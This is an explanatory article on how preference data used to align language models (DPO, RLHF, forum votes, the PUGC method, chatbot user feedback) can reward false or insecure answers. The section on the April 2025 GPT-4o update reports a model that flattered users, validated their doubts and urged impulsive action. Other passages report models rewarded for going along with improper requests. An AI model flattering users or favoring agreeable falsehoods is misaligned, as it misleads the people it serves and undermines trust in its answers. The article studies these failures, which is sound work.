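# Data quality and truthfulness in the preference data used to align language models

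## What preference data is and how it can be wrong

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, or a program standing in for one, judged better. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and use them late in a language model's training, after it has learned to predict text and usually after it has imitated some example answers. They use the data to shape how helpful, polite and long the model's answers are and, they hope, how truthful.

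Comparisons are practical because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject. They also avoid the need for a formula that captures what people want from an answer, which nobody has managed to write. But a preference label records only which answer somebody favored, not whether that answer was correct.

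### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them prompts that came mostly from its customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Each ranking can be split into pairs (four responses give six pairs, nine give 36). A preference pair contains the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but not the contractor's reasons for the ranking.

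OpenAI then trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To fit such a network, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two responses to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and P is the probability that a person picks a. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. P is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when r(a) is one point higher than r(b), and about 95% when it is three points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

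The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. The scale therefore has no fixed point above which an answer counts as acceptable. The formula also has no term for whether an answer is true.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm trains the language model to write responses that score well. The further the language model moves from its starting point, the more the algorithm penalizes it, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

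Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They started from the language model that would solve the penalized RLHF problem exactly, and worked backwards to the reward it implies. That reward depends on how much more probable the trained model makes a response than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences, the common term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which training makes as small as possible on average over all pairs:

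loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[π(W | x) / π₀(W | x)] − β · log[π(L | x) / π₀(L | x)] )

The prompt is x, the chosen response is W (for winner) and the rejected one is L (for loser). The model in training gives W the probability π(W | x), and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it the probability π₀(W | x). The logarithm of the ratio of π to π₀ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of W. A larger value of β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

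Each training step raises the model's score for the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the rejected response higher. All pairs start with equal weight. Later, the pairs with the most weight are those whose labels conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the data, and these probably include many wrong labels.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under an assumption that usually goes unstated. For data quality, this matters less than the fact that both methods use the same preference pairs and, in their standard forms, the same formula, so an error in the pairs affects both.

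### Who supplies the labels, and what they judge

Labs have given paid raters quite different instructions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers for Anthropic to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful and otherwise left them to their own intuitions. The researchers did not expect the workers to check facts much, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. At OpenAI, raters put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they graded the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that putting them first in training would have forced difficult design decisions about when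 a model should refuse.

Practice has since become stricter, at least where outsiders can see it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA had commissioned, with three to five raters on each. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree. All raters could search the web to check claims, and none could use a language model. Even so, the guidelines rank overall helpfulness first and correctness second, and under correctness they list following the instructions before factual accuracy. It is hard to know how typical this is of the leading companies because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

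Chatbot users get much less guidance. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set no grading rubric because they saw no way to hold so many people to a consistent one. Commercial chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and sometimes show a user two answers side by side.

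Datasets such as Stanford Human Preferences draw on forum votes. Nobody asked the voters a question, and they voted for their own reasons, not to train a model.

LLM judges follow a written rubric. OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled two widely used datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues argue that such data can be no better than the judge that labeled it. GPT-4 picked the right answer in 86% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and it tends to favor its own answers.

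### Three defects

A label can differ from what the rater actually prefers. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reviewed a sample of the Anthropic data and found clear mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The chosen response kept discussing board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Raters may not catch such errors even in their own work. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences, and training reward models on the unstable labels did not visibly change the usual metrics.

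Disagreement between raters is a poor measure of this defect, though. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But Yeh and colleagues examined low-agreement samples and traced most of the disagreement to subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds. Those raters had different preferences and reported them correctly.

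A rater can also sincerely prefer a false answer, in which case the label accurately records the rater's preference. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 Arena comparisons using a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The sample is small, and the result does not separate careless clicks from sincere votes for answers the voters had not checked.

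In some pairs, both answers are false. The Anthropic interface had no "both are bad" option, so a worker who faced two wrong answers had to choose at random or on some irrelevant detail. Arena has that option. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. Voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time, though not all of those answers were false, since people also reject clumsy or evasive ones. The share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on the same pairs, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Voters had become harder to satisfy, and a dataset that records only winners and losers would not show the change.

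NVIDIA's raters could mark "neither response is valid", and the company dropped any sample that received at least one such mark. The guidelines reserve this mark for egregious cases. In their example, one answer about the 2024 European football championship names the right winner but the wrong date and city, while another gets the date and city right but the winner wrong. Under the guidelines, raters should prefer the first answer. This is sensible, but it still puts a response with two false statements into the data as the chosen one.

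### How a clean label teaches a falsehood

Using more raters, or more careful ones, can correct misreported preferences, but it doesn't help when people really do prefer a false answer. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, use the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A rater may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the bare word "Canberra". If every rater consistently had that preference, the label would record it accurately, and a reward model that fit the label correctly would give Sydney the higher score.

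With two answers, each true or false, there are four possible combinations.

| Which is true | Chosen | Rejected | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "Canberra, a planned city inland from the coast." | "Canberra." | Favors detail; the pair does not separate true from false |
| Only the chosen | "Canberra." | "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city." | Raises the true answer over the false one |
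| Only the rejected | "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city." | "Canberra." | Raises the false answer over the true one |
| Neither | "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city." | "Melbourne." | Raises one false answer over another |

Even when only the chosen answer is true, the model can learn the wrong preference. The true answer here is also the shorter one, and a single pair doesn't show whether it was chosen for its truth or its length. When only the rejected answer is true, ordinary DPO trains the model to favour the false one. Chaduvula and colleagues call this the critical failure case, and their method, F-DPO, swaps the two labels before training.

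Lambert points out that a model can learn from a pair of incorrect answers if the label is good, since the chosen answer may be less wrong. That seems right when the chosen answer is a long essay with one error and the rejected one has ten. But if both answers name the wrong capital of Australia, the model can't learn from the pair that the capital is Canberra.

Training on such pairs can affect a model's judgments well beyond them. Bai and colleagues' test of their reward model included a question about how US presidential elections work. The model strongly preferred a fluent response that got the number of electors wrong to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. It chose correctly on 86% of the test, but in all three of its confident failures it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. The election result is weaker evidence because researchers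 wrote the misleading answer by hand, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

The direction of labeling errors matters at least as much as their number. Random errors fall on either side by chance, so with enough labels they largely cancel out. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), RLHF's standard assumption is that disagreement is noise around one fixed preference, which aggregation recovers. Systematic errors lean one way, so collecting more labels doesn't remove them. If raters share a preference for confident answers, even false ones, more labels will reinforce the reward model's error. Misreported preferences can be random, like a stray click, or systematic, like a habit of picking the left-hand answer.

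### Measuring truthfulness and safety

The obvious way to check a reward model is to test whether it predicts labels it was not trained on. This test does not measure whether the model favors true answers, because the held-out labels come from the same kind of rater as the training labels and share the same biases.

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness but not honesty, because measuring honesty would require comparing a model's answers with its beliefs, which they had no way to determine. Their first test measured how often models invented details in tasks such as summarizing, where every fact should come from the supplied text. The rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. The second test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that are easy to answer falsely because of common misconceptions. It rates answers for informativeness as well as truth, since a model that always replies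 "I have no comment" never says anything false. They acknowledged that the two tests capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

The format of a test can also affect whether a model appears to have become more truthful. After Chaduvula and colleagues fine-tuned one model on factually correct example answers, its written answers on TruthfulQA moved closer to the reference answers, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell from 50% to 39%.

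Many recent studies use an LLM judge instead. The same study used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and counted anything below 5 as a hallucination, meaning an answer with made-up or false content. On a sample, its scores correlated well with human scores (0.8). But GPT-4o-mini had also labeled the training data, so the trained model could learn errors that the judge would then miss in grading. The judge's factuality scores also mixed truth with safety. It gave 1 out of 10 to a response that played along with a request to break an agency's encryption, on the grounds that the response promoted illegal acts.

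Safety has been no easier to define. OpenAI first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful" but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group, and used automatic toxicity scores. These scores detect abusive language, so they would miss a polite answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug. Anthropic collected a separate dataset in which workers tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful of two responses.

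## Turning forum posts, reviews and votes into preference data

Paid comparisons are expensive, and the web already holds millions of answers that readers have voted on for free. Developers turn this material into preference pairs in two ways. They can take two answers to the same question and mark the one with more votes as chosen. Or they can ignore votes and have a judge model grade a language model's answers against a single post or review, used as a reference text. Neither method includes checking the post against evidence.

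### Pairing answers by votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted reward models that could learn from a few thousand human comparisons. They added an earlier training stage, preference model pre-training, in which the model learned from millions of pairs taken from websites. Most of these pairs, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each answer got a score:

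score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total got −1. The researchers then sampled two answers with different scores for each question and skipped questions without such a pair. The score is logarithmic, so each further point takes about twice as many votes. Answers with seven and eight upvotes both score 3, so they never form a pair, while 15 upvotes score 4. The asker's acceptance of an answer counts for about as much as doubling its votes.

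Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit. The researchers used only subreddits (topic forums) they thought were good, and treated the comment with more upvotes as the better one. A further 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia passages where an editor had undone suspected vandalism, with the restored version treated as better than the one it replaced. These pairs come closest to a truth label, since some vandals insert deliberately misleading claims, but they made up only about a sixth of the mixture.

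The extra stage made models above roughly a billion parameters clearly more accurate when they had 500 human comparisons to learn from, and it still helped, but less, when they had 5,000. It helped more when the researchers simplified the web data by teaching the model separately that A is good and B is bad, rather than that A beats B. This change added about five percentage points of accuracy at 500 comparisons. The researchers suspect that a detailed ranking learned from votes often conflicts with the ranking in the human data, so the model has to unlearn it. Their tests covered summaries, everyday common sense and moral judgments, but don't show whether votes help a model recognize true answers.

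Raw vote counts also favor early comments, which have more time to collect readers. Stanford researchers corrected for this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023), which has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits on subjects from cooking to law. SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment appeared no earlier than the other. For example, it includes a pair in which a comment from 11 a.m. has 90 points and one from 9 a.m. has 40. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out, because the earlier comment's head start might explain its lead.

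The size of the lead matters too. The SHP team suggests training only on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other, and taking no more than five pairs from any post. On the cooking data, training on this smaller set made the model more accurate on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5, with no real loss on pairs with higher ratios. When scores are low, however, a difference of a few votes is enough to meet the twofold threshold. Reddit scores start at 1, so a comment with three net upvotes has twice the score of a comment with one.

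A model trained on all of SHP predicted which comment voters preferred 72% to 73% of the time overall, and 65% to 80% of the time on individual subreddits. SHP's documentation warns that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one and that most comments cite no sources. It names AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations, as an exception, but that subreddit supplies under 1% of the pairs, a ninth as many as AskScienceFiction, a forum about fictional worlds.

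Vote-based preference datasets have since grown. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* draws on Stack Exchange as well as Reddit and has more than a million examples. WorldPM (2025) trained reward models on many millions of forum pairs.

### What votes measure

Few readers vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. Voters can usually see the current score, and it influences them.

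Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, showed this with a randomized experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial up-vote and others a down-vote, so differences in quality could not explain the results. The next person to view an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to rate it favorably, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Down-votes attracted more down-votes but also corrective up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor's (2013) summary for general readers, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that a high rating doesn't necessarily imply high quality.

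An average rise of 25% is too small to turn a tie into a two-to-one lead, so SHP's advice on ratios should remove much of this effect, but it won't remove all of it. According to MIT News, the up-voted comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating, and a comment that keeps attracting votes can pass any reasonable threshold. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in information technology or economics, so programming forums may be less affected.

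The pattern was different on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments and checked the scores four days later. One up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but did not significantly raise the average for comments. One down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. Reddit shows higher-scoring comments first, so a down-vote also reduces the number of people who read a comment.

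The result for comments matters most for preference data because SHP compares comments. A correct comment that annoys its first reader may end up with a lower score than a weaker one, or fail to reach the score of 2 that SHP requires. The posting-time rule does not prevent this, since the comment can lose to a later one as easily as to an earlier one.

These problems matter for truthfulness mainly if votes fail to pick out the correct answers. The best test of whether they do comes from computer security, where specialists can grade answers against fixed criteria. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined 1,429 answers with Java security code on Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange site for programmers. They found that 644 (45%) were insecure, for example because the code used broken encryption or accepted any server's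 certificate without checking it.

Votes didn't separate the insecure answers from the secure ones. A test that compares the ranks of the scores showed no difference (p = 0.97). The insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5, probably because a few very popular ones pull up the average. Acceptance didn't separate the two groups either, since 239 of the 536 accepted answers were insecure, again 45%. Reputation didn't help much, as 34% of the answers from the site's most trusted users were insecure.

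In a typical case, a programmer's app can't connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate. Someone posts code that switches off the verification, and grateful readers vote for the answer because the error disappears. The danger becomes visible only when somebody attacks the app. Among answers about encrypted connections, 70% were insecure. The largest group of near-identical insecure snippets came from 32 answers, 13 of which askers had accepted. One of the 32 answers carried a warning, and comments under six mentioned the problem.

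Even a good warning may not lower an insecure answer's score. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) studied insecure snippets that had ended up in Android apps and found that insecure answers with a security warning scored significantly higher than those without one. Perhaps widely read answers collect both votes and warnings. A warning in a comment would also never reach a reward model trained on Askell and colleagues' Stack Exchange pairs, which contain only the question and the answer.

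Votes also stay on an answer after the facts behind them change. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 52,177 answers that a commenter had apparently called obsolete. Their manual check found that about three-quarters of these really were. Readers had flagged 58% within a day of posting, so those answers were probably out of date from the start. In a hand-checked sample, only about a fifth of the answers were later updated. Askers had accepted 44% of the flagged answers, which adds a point in Askell and colleagues' formula. These figures cover acceptance and editing rather than vote totals, but they show that an answer with a known error can keep its standing for years.

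SHP's posting-time rule would help with some of these. If an old, insecure answer has more votes than a newer, secure one, the rule drops the pair. This keeps the model from learning the wrong preference, but doesn't teach it the right one.

This evidence comes from programming, and mostly from security. Insecure code is hard for voters to spot because it usually runs. Votes may track correctness better where a wrong answer fails at once, for example when a command produces an error message. Questions about medicine, law or history seem closer to the security case because readers can rarely test an answer before voting on it.

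### Using a post as the reference text

Vote-based pairing needs two answers to the same question, but most online writing has no second answer to compare. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) present a way to use this writing. They reason that people write posts and reviews to tell others something worth knowing, so each text is likely to answer some reader's question. Their method, PUGC, has six steps.

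1. **Select texts.** Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, grades each text from 1 to 5 as a source of questions and answers. PUGC keeps those with a 4 or 5.
2. **Write a question.** The model that will later undergo training reads a text and writes a question that the text could answer. The question must make sense without the text.
3. **Filter.** The same model reads the text and the question together and replies "True" or "False" to whether the text contains good information on the question. PUGC drops the pair if the reply is "False".
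4. **Sample responses.** The model answers the question several times without seeing the text. Some randomness in the sampling makes the answers differ.
5. **Score.** Prometheus, an LLM judge with seven billion parameters, reads the question, one response and the original text, and gives the response 1 to 5 points. It does this eight times per response to steady the result.
6. **Pair.** The response with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one. In a tie for the top score the shortest response wins, and in a tie for the bottom score the longest one loses, to discourage padding.

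PUGC scores response number j as y_j = RM(a_j | x, d), where RM is the judge, a_j the response, x the question and d the text. Ordinary methods that score sampled responses use RM(a_j | x), so PUGC adds only d at this step. The preference pair doesn't include d, and both responses come from the model.

The main experiment used 60,000 texts from Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The term "user-generated" fits them only loosely, because they include general web pages, mathematics and computer code as well as text from Stack Exchange. A separate experiment used book reviews from Goodreads.

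Tan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 questions with its own. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins after correcting for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. As a baseline, they trained the same model on the same number of prompts from UltraFeedback, with the same judge but no reference text. They also removed parts of PUGC one at a time.

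| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.11% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback prompts | 26.56% |
| PUGC, complete | 35.93% |
| PUGC without the reference text | 31.12% |
| PUGC without the filter | 28.92% |
| PUGC with a random text as reference | 16.74% |

PUGC beats the baseline by 9.4 points, and by 4.6 without the reference text, so about half of the advantage comes from the questions and the other half from the reference text. Tan and colleagues mapped the questions in PUGC, UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval and found that PUGC's resemble AlpacaEval's more closely than UltraFeedback's do, which may be one reason for the gain from the questions.

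When Prometheus was given a random reference, the model ended up slightly worse than it started. Prometheus evidently relies heavily on the reference text, and an unrelated one leads it to pick the wrong responses. This supports the claim that a relevant text carries useful information, but it also suggests that a relevant text containing errors would mislead Prometheus.

The headline comparison is the most favorable of several. PUGC's lead was about 2 points when the researchers started from a less polished version of Mistral, 3 points with a different training method, and 2 points with a newer Mistral model. The results also depended heavily on the judge. PUGC reached only 16% when the researchers replaced Prometheus with Skywork, a reward model that had scored well on standard tests but, unlike Prometheus, had not been trained to grade against reference answers. Skywork with UltraFeedback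 prompts reached 30.85%, which would cut PUGC's lead over the best baseline roughly in half. However, the paper lists the same win rates and answer length for an unrelated run, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

The researchers also checked whether the reference text brings Prometheus closer to human judgment. Two graduate students labeled 400 pairs of responses and agreed on 191. On those, Prometheus matched the students 57% of the time without the text and 65% with it. When ties were treated differently, the figures were 63% and 69%. The gain is modest, and it doesn't show that the text made Prometheus better at spotting errors, because the students recorded which response they preferred.

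Training on book reviews also worked well. On questions about books, the resulting model had a win rate 7% higher than the strongest alternative, PUGC with general web text. Reviews suit this use because they mostly report the writer's opinion, and a reader who wants an opinion loses little if it is debatable.

### Quality, safety and truth in PUGC's tests

Tan and colleagues tested whether text quality matters as much as quantity. They trained models on texts that Llama had graded 4 or 5, on texts graded 2 or 3, and on ungraded texts, each at several dataset sizes. More data clearly improved the win rate, but the grade made little difference. They concluded that PUGC is robust to variation in quality.

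Llama was instructed to grade quality by whether a text is complete, well organized and insightful, not by whether its claims are true. It was to reserve the top grade for texts with original ideas that "challenge conventional thinking". A clear, confident post about a quack remedy could get a 5 even if a correct but disorganized note got a 2. The test therefore can't show that false texts do little harm. The later filter was also left in place, and it may have removed many of the worst texts before they could affect training. The grades are rough too. On 100 pairs of texts that Llama had graded far apart, people agreed with its ordering 74% of the time.

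The researchers measured safety with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, privacy and physical health. The starting model scored 71.9, the UltraFeedback baseline 70.4 and PUGC 72.0. When the researchers added 1,000 unsafe texts to the collection and repeated the training, PUGC's score fell to 71.5. The drop was small, but the unsafe texts made up less than 2% of the total, and the filter may have removed some of them. Any that remained could only influence which of the model's own responses won.

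In the paper's appendix, however, the model's safety score on BigGen Bench, which grades written answers from 1 to 5, fell from 3.75 to 3.20 after PUGC. It fell almost as far, to 3.22, after training on UltraFeedback prompts, so web text is probably not the cause. Still, a model that recognizes the safe option in a multiple-choice test can write a less safe answer of its own.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that PUGC "does not explicitly account for the safety, accuracy, or truthfulness" of the texts it uses. They add that harmful content is rare, citing a report from the social network X that 0.0123% of posts broke its rules over six months. But an ordinary mistake about history or medicine usually breaks no rule, so that figure is weak evidence of how often posts are wrong.

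The filter's prompt does include accuracy, instructing the model to check whether the text contains "accurate, comprehensive, profound, creative, and insightful information" relevant to the question. The model must give a one-word answer covering all five qualities, with no sources to consult and no room to reason. It may reject a false claim if its training lets it detect the error. Otherwise it can judge only whether the text seems to answer the question.

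The appendix also reports the paper's only direct measurement of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model's score fell from 52.26 before PUGC to 42.77 after, while its win rate doubled. Tan and colleagues suggest that this may be an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that often accompanies preference training. They give no TruthfulQA score for the UltraFeedback baseline, so the fall could come from the web texts, the judge, or DPO in general. Chaduvula and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that the test format may also contribute. The fall doesn't prove that PUGC teaches falsehoods.

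One of the sample pairs in the paper shows how this could happen. The source text describes a workshop on the future of journalism, written when tablet computers were new. PUGC turned it into a question about trends in the media industry. The chosen response cites a source for each of its many precise figures, including a forecast that digital subscriptions would bring in $52 billion by 2024. The rejected response covers much the same trends without the statistics. Some of the figures may be right, but the source text is too old to confirm them, so Prometheus could not distinguish real statistics from invented ones.

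### A popular false post, step by step

Suppose someone on a cooking forum asks how to keep a steak juicy. The top answer, with 400 upvotes, recommends searing it first because the crust seals in the juices. This common belief is false. Seared meat keeps losing juice, and searing mainly adds flavor. Another answer, with 30 upvotes, explains the mistake and recommends a thermometer.

Under Askell and colleagues' formula, the false answer scores 9 and the true one 5, so the false answer becomes the chosen answer. SHP drops the pair if the false answer was posted first, but includes it if the false answer was posted second. An included pair counts as especially reliable under the advice on score ratios, because the false answer's score is about 13 times the true one's.

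PUGC doesn't use votes, but the post may still pass its filters. The post is clear, detailed and complete, so Llama gives it a 4. The model in training then turns it into the question "How can I keep a steak juicy?" and judges whether the post contains good information on that question. If the model has learned that the claim is a myth, it may output "False", which removes the post. Otherwise, it outputs "True", because the post plainly answers the question.

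The model now answers the question several times. One response repeats the claim about sealing in the juices. Another says that the crust doesn't hold juice in and that the cook should watch the temperature. Prometheus compares both with the post, which its instructions describe as a document with relevant information. Accuracy is one of several qualities it has to weigh, and the post is its only evidence. It gives the first response a 5 and the second, which contradicts the post, a 3. If these are the highest and lowest scores, DPO trains the model to prefer the myth to the correction. PUGC doesn't check the post against outside sources, which could have caught the error.

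Vote-based pairing uses the post's own words as the chosen answer, so a reward model can learn a false claim it has never seen before. PUGC can only choose among responses the model already gives. If the model never repeats a myth, a post containing that myth can't add it to the data, though it can still make a response that corrects the myth lose to one that doesn't mention it. With PUGC, a false post does the most damage on questions where the model gives both true and false answers, because the post then determines which one is preferred.

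## Feedback from chatbot users: errors, politeness and deliberate falsehood

Unlike forum voters, chatbot users judge answers to their own questions, so they know better than any hired rater what they wanted. But nobody trains these users or checks their judgments, and many of them can't tell whether an answer is true, since they may have asked because they didn't know the subject.

Chatbot users give feedback in three forms. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, so it doesn't produce a preference pair. Developers can use it as a reward signal, or train on it with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a method related to DPO that needs only a good or bad mark on each response. A side-by-side vote produces a pair directly. A follow-up message, such as a correction, a rephrased question or a word of thanks, needs interpreting first, usually by a language model.

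OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Those who opt out can still rate answers, but OpenAI warns that this feedback includes the entire conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

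OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released within days, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up at once and discover the plan's flaws months later, after the rating has already influenced the model.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 with more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, as votes on Chatbot Arena also do, and this probably amplified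 the shift.

A hypothetical example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest correction scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the correction gets the higher combined score, 7.2 to 6.6. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, even though each answer's scores on the two signals are the same as before.

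It isn't clear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no training runs that separated the changes.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the checks it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because a trial with a small number of users went well. The company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the trial measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had trained the model to increase. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the model had improved.

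OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with mistakes that users eventually discover, but mistakes they never notice won't lower their satisfaction.

### What users' reactions can teach a model

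*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines follow-up messages in two public collections of chats. In LMSYS-chat-1M, people were mostly trying out models, while WildChat contains more everyday tasks. The researchers labeled every user turn after the first in about 110 conversations. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, mostly negative.

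Prompts that led users to praise the model were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise it for going along with improper requests. Some LMSYS users praised it to encourage further harmful answers. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reward some of its safety failures.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or given the complaint, and fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen conversations. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, hand-written questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded both tests. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat conversations.

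| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench, the easier test, but lowered them on WildBench, the harder one. With LMSYS conversations, WildBench scores fell again for both models, and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users haven't said follows those requests less closely. For example, if a user asks for a shorter answer in a second message, training on the shortened answer teaches the model to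 be brief with people who didn't ask for that.

The simpler method, which used KTO to promote praised responses and suppress criticized ones, gave mixed results. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data, but raised Mistral's score with WildChat data.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of the disappointment to the graders. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had another model plant one error in each, such as a wrong name or a reversed condition. Two models then tried to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's comment on the error. The comment raised the share of repaired answers from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 43% to 78% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.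 A comment that only called the answer wrong raised the shares by about 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

On complaints from real chats, feedback raised the rates from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. For cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the right one in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's, and otherwise preferred the faulty revision or called a tie.

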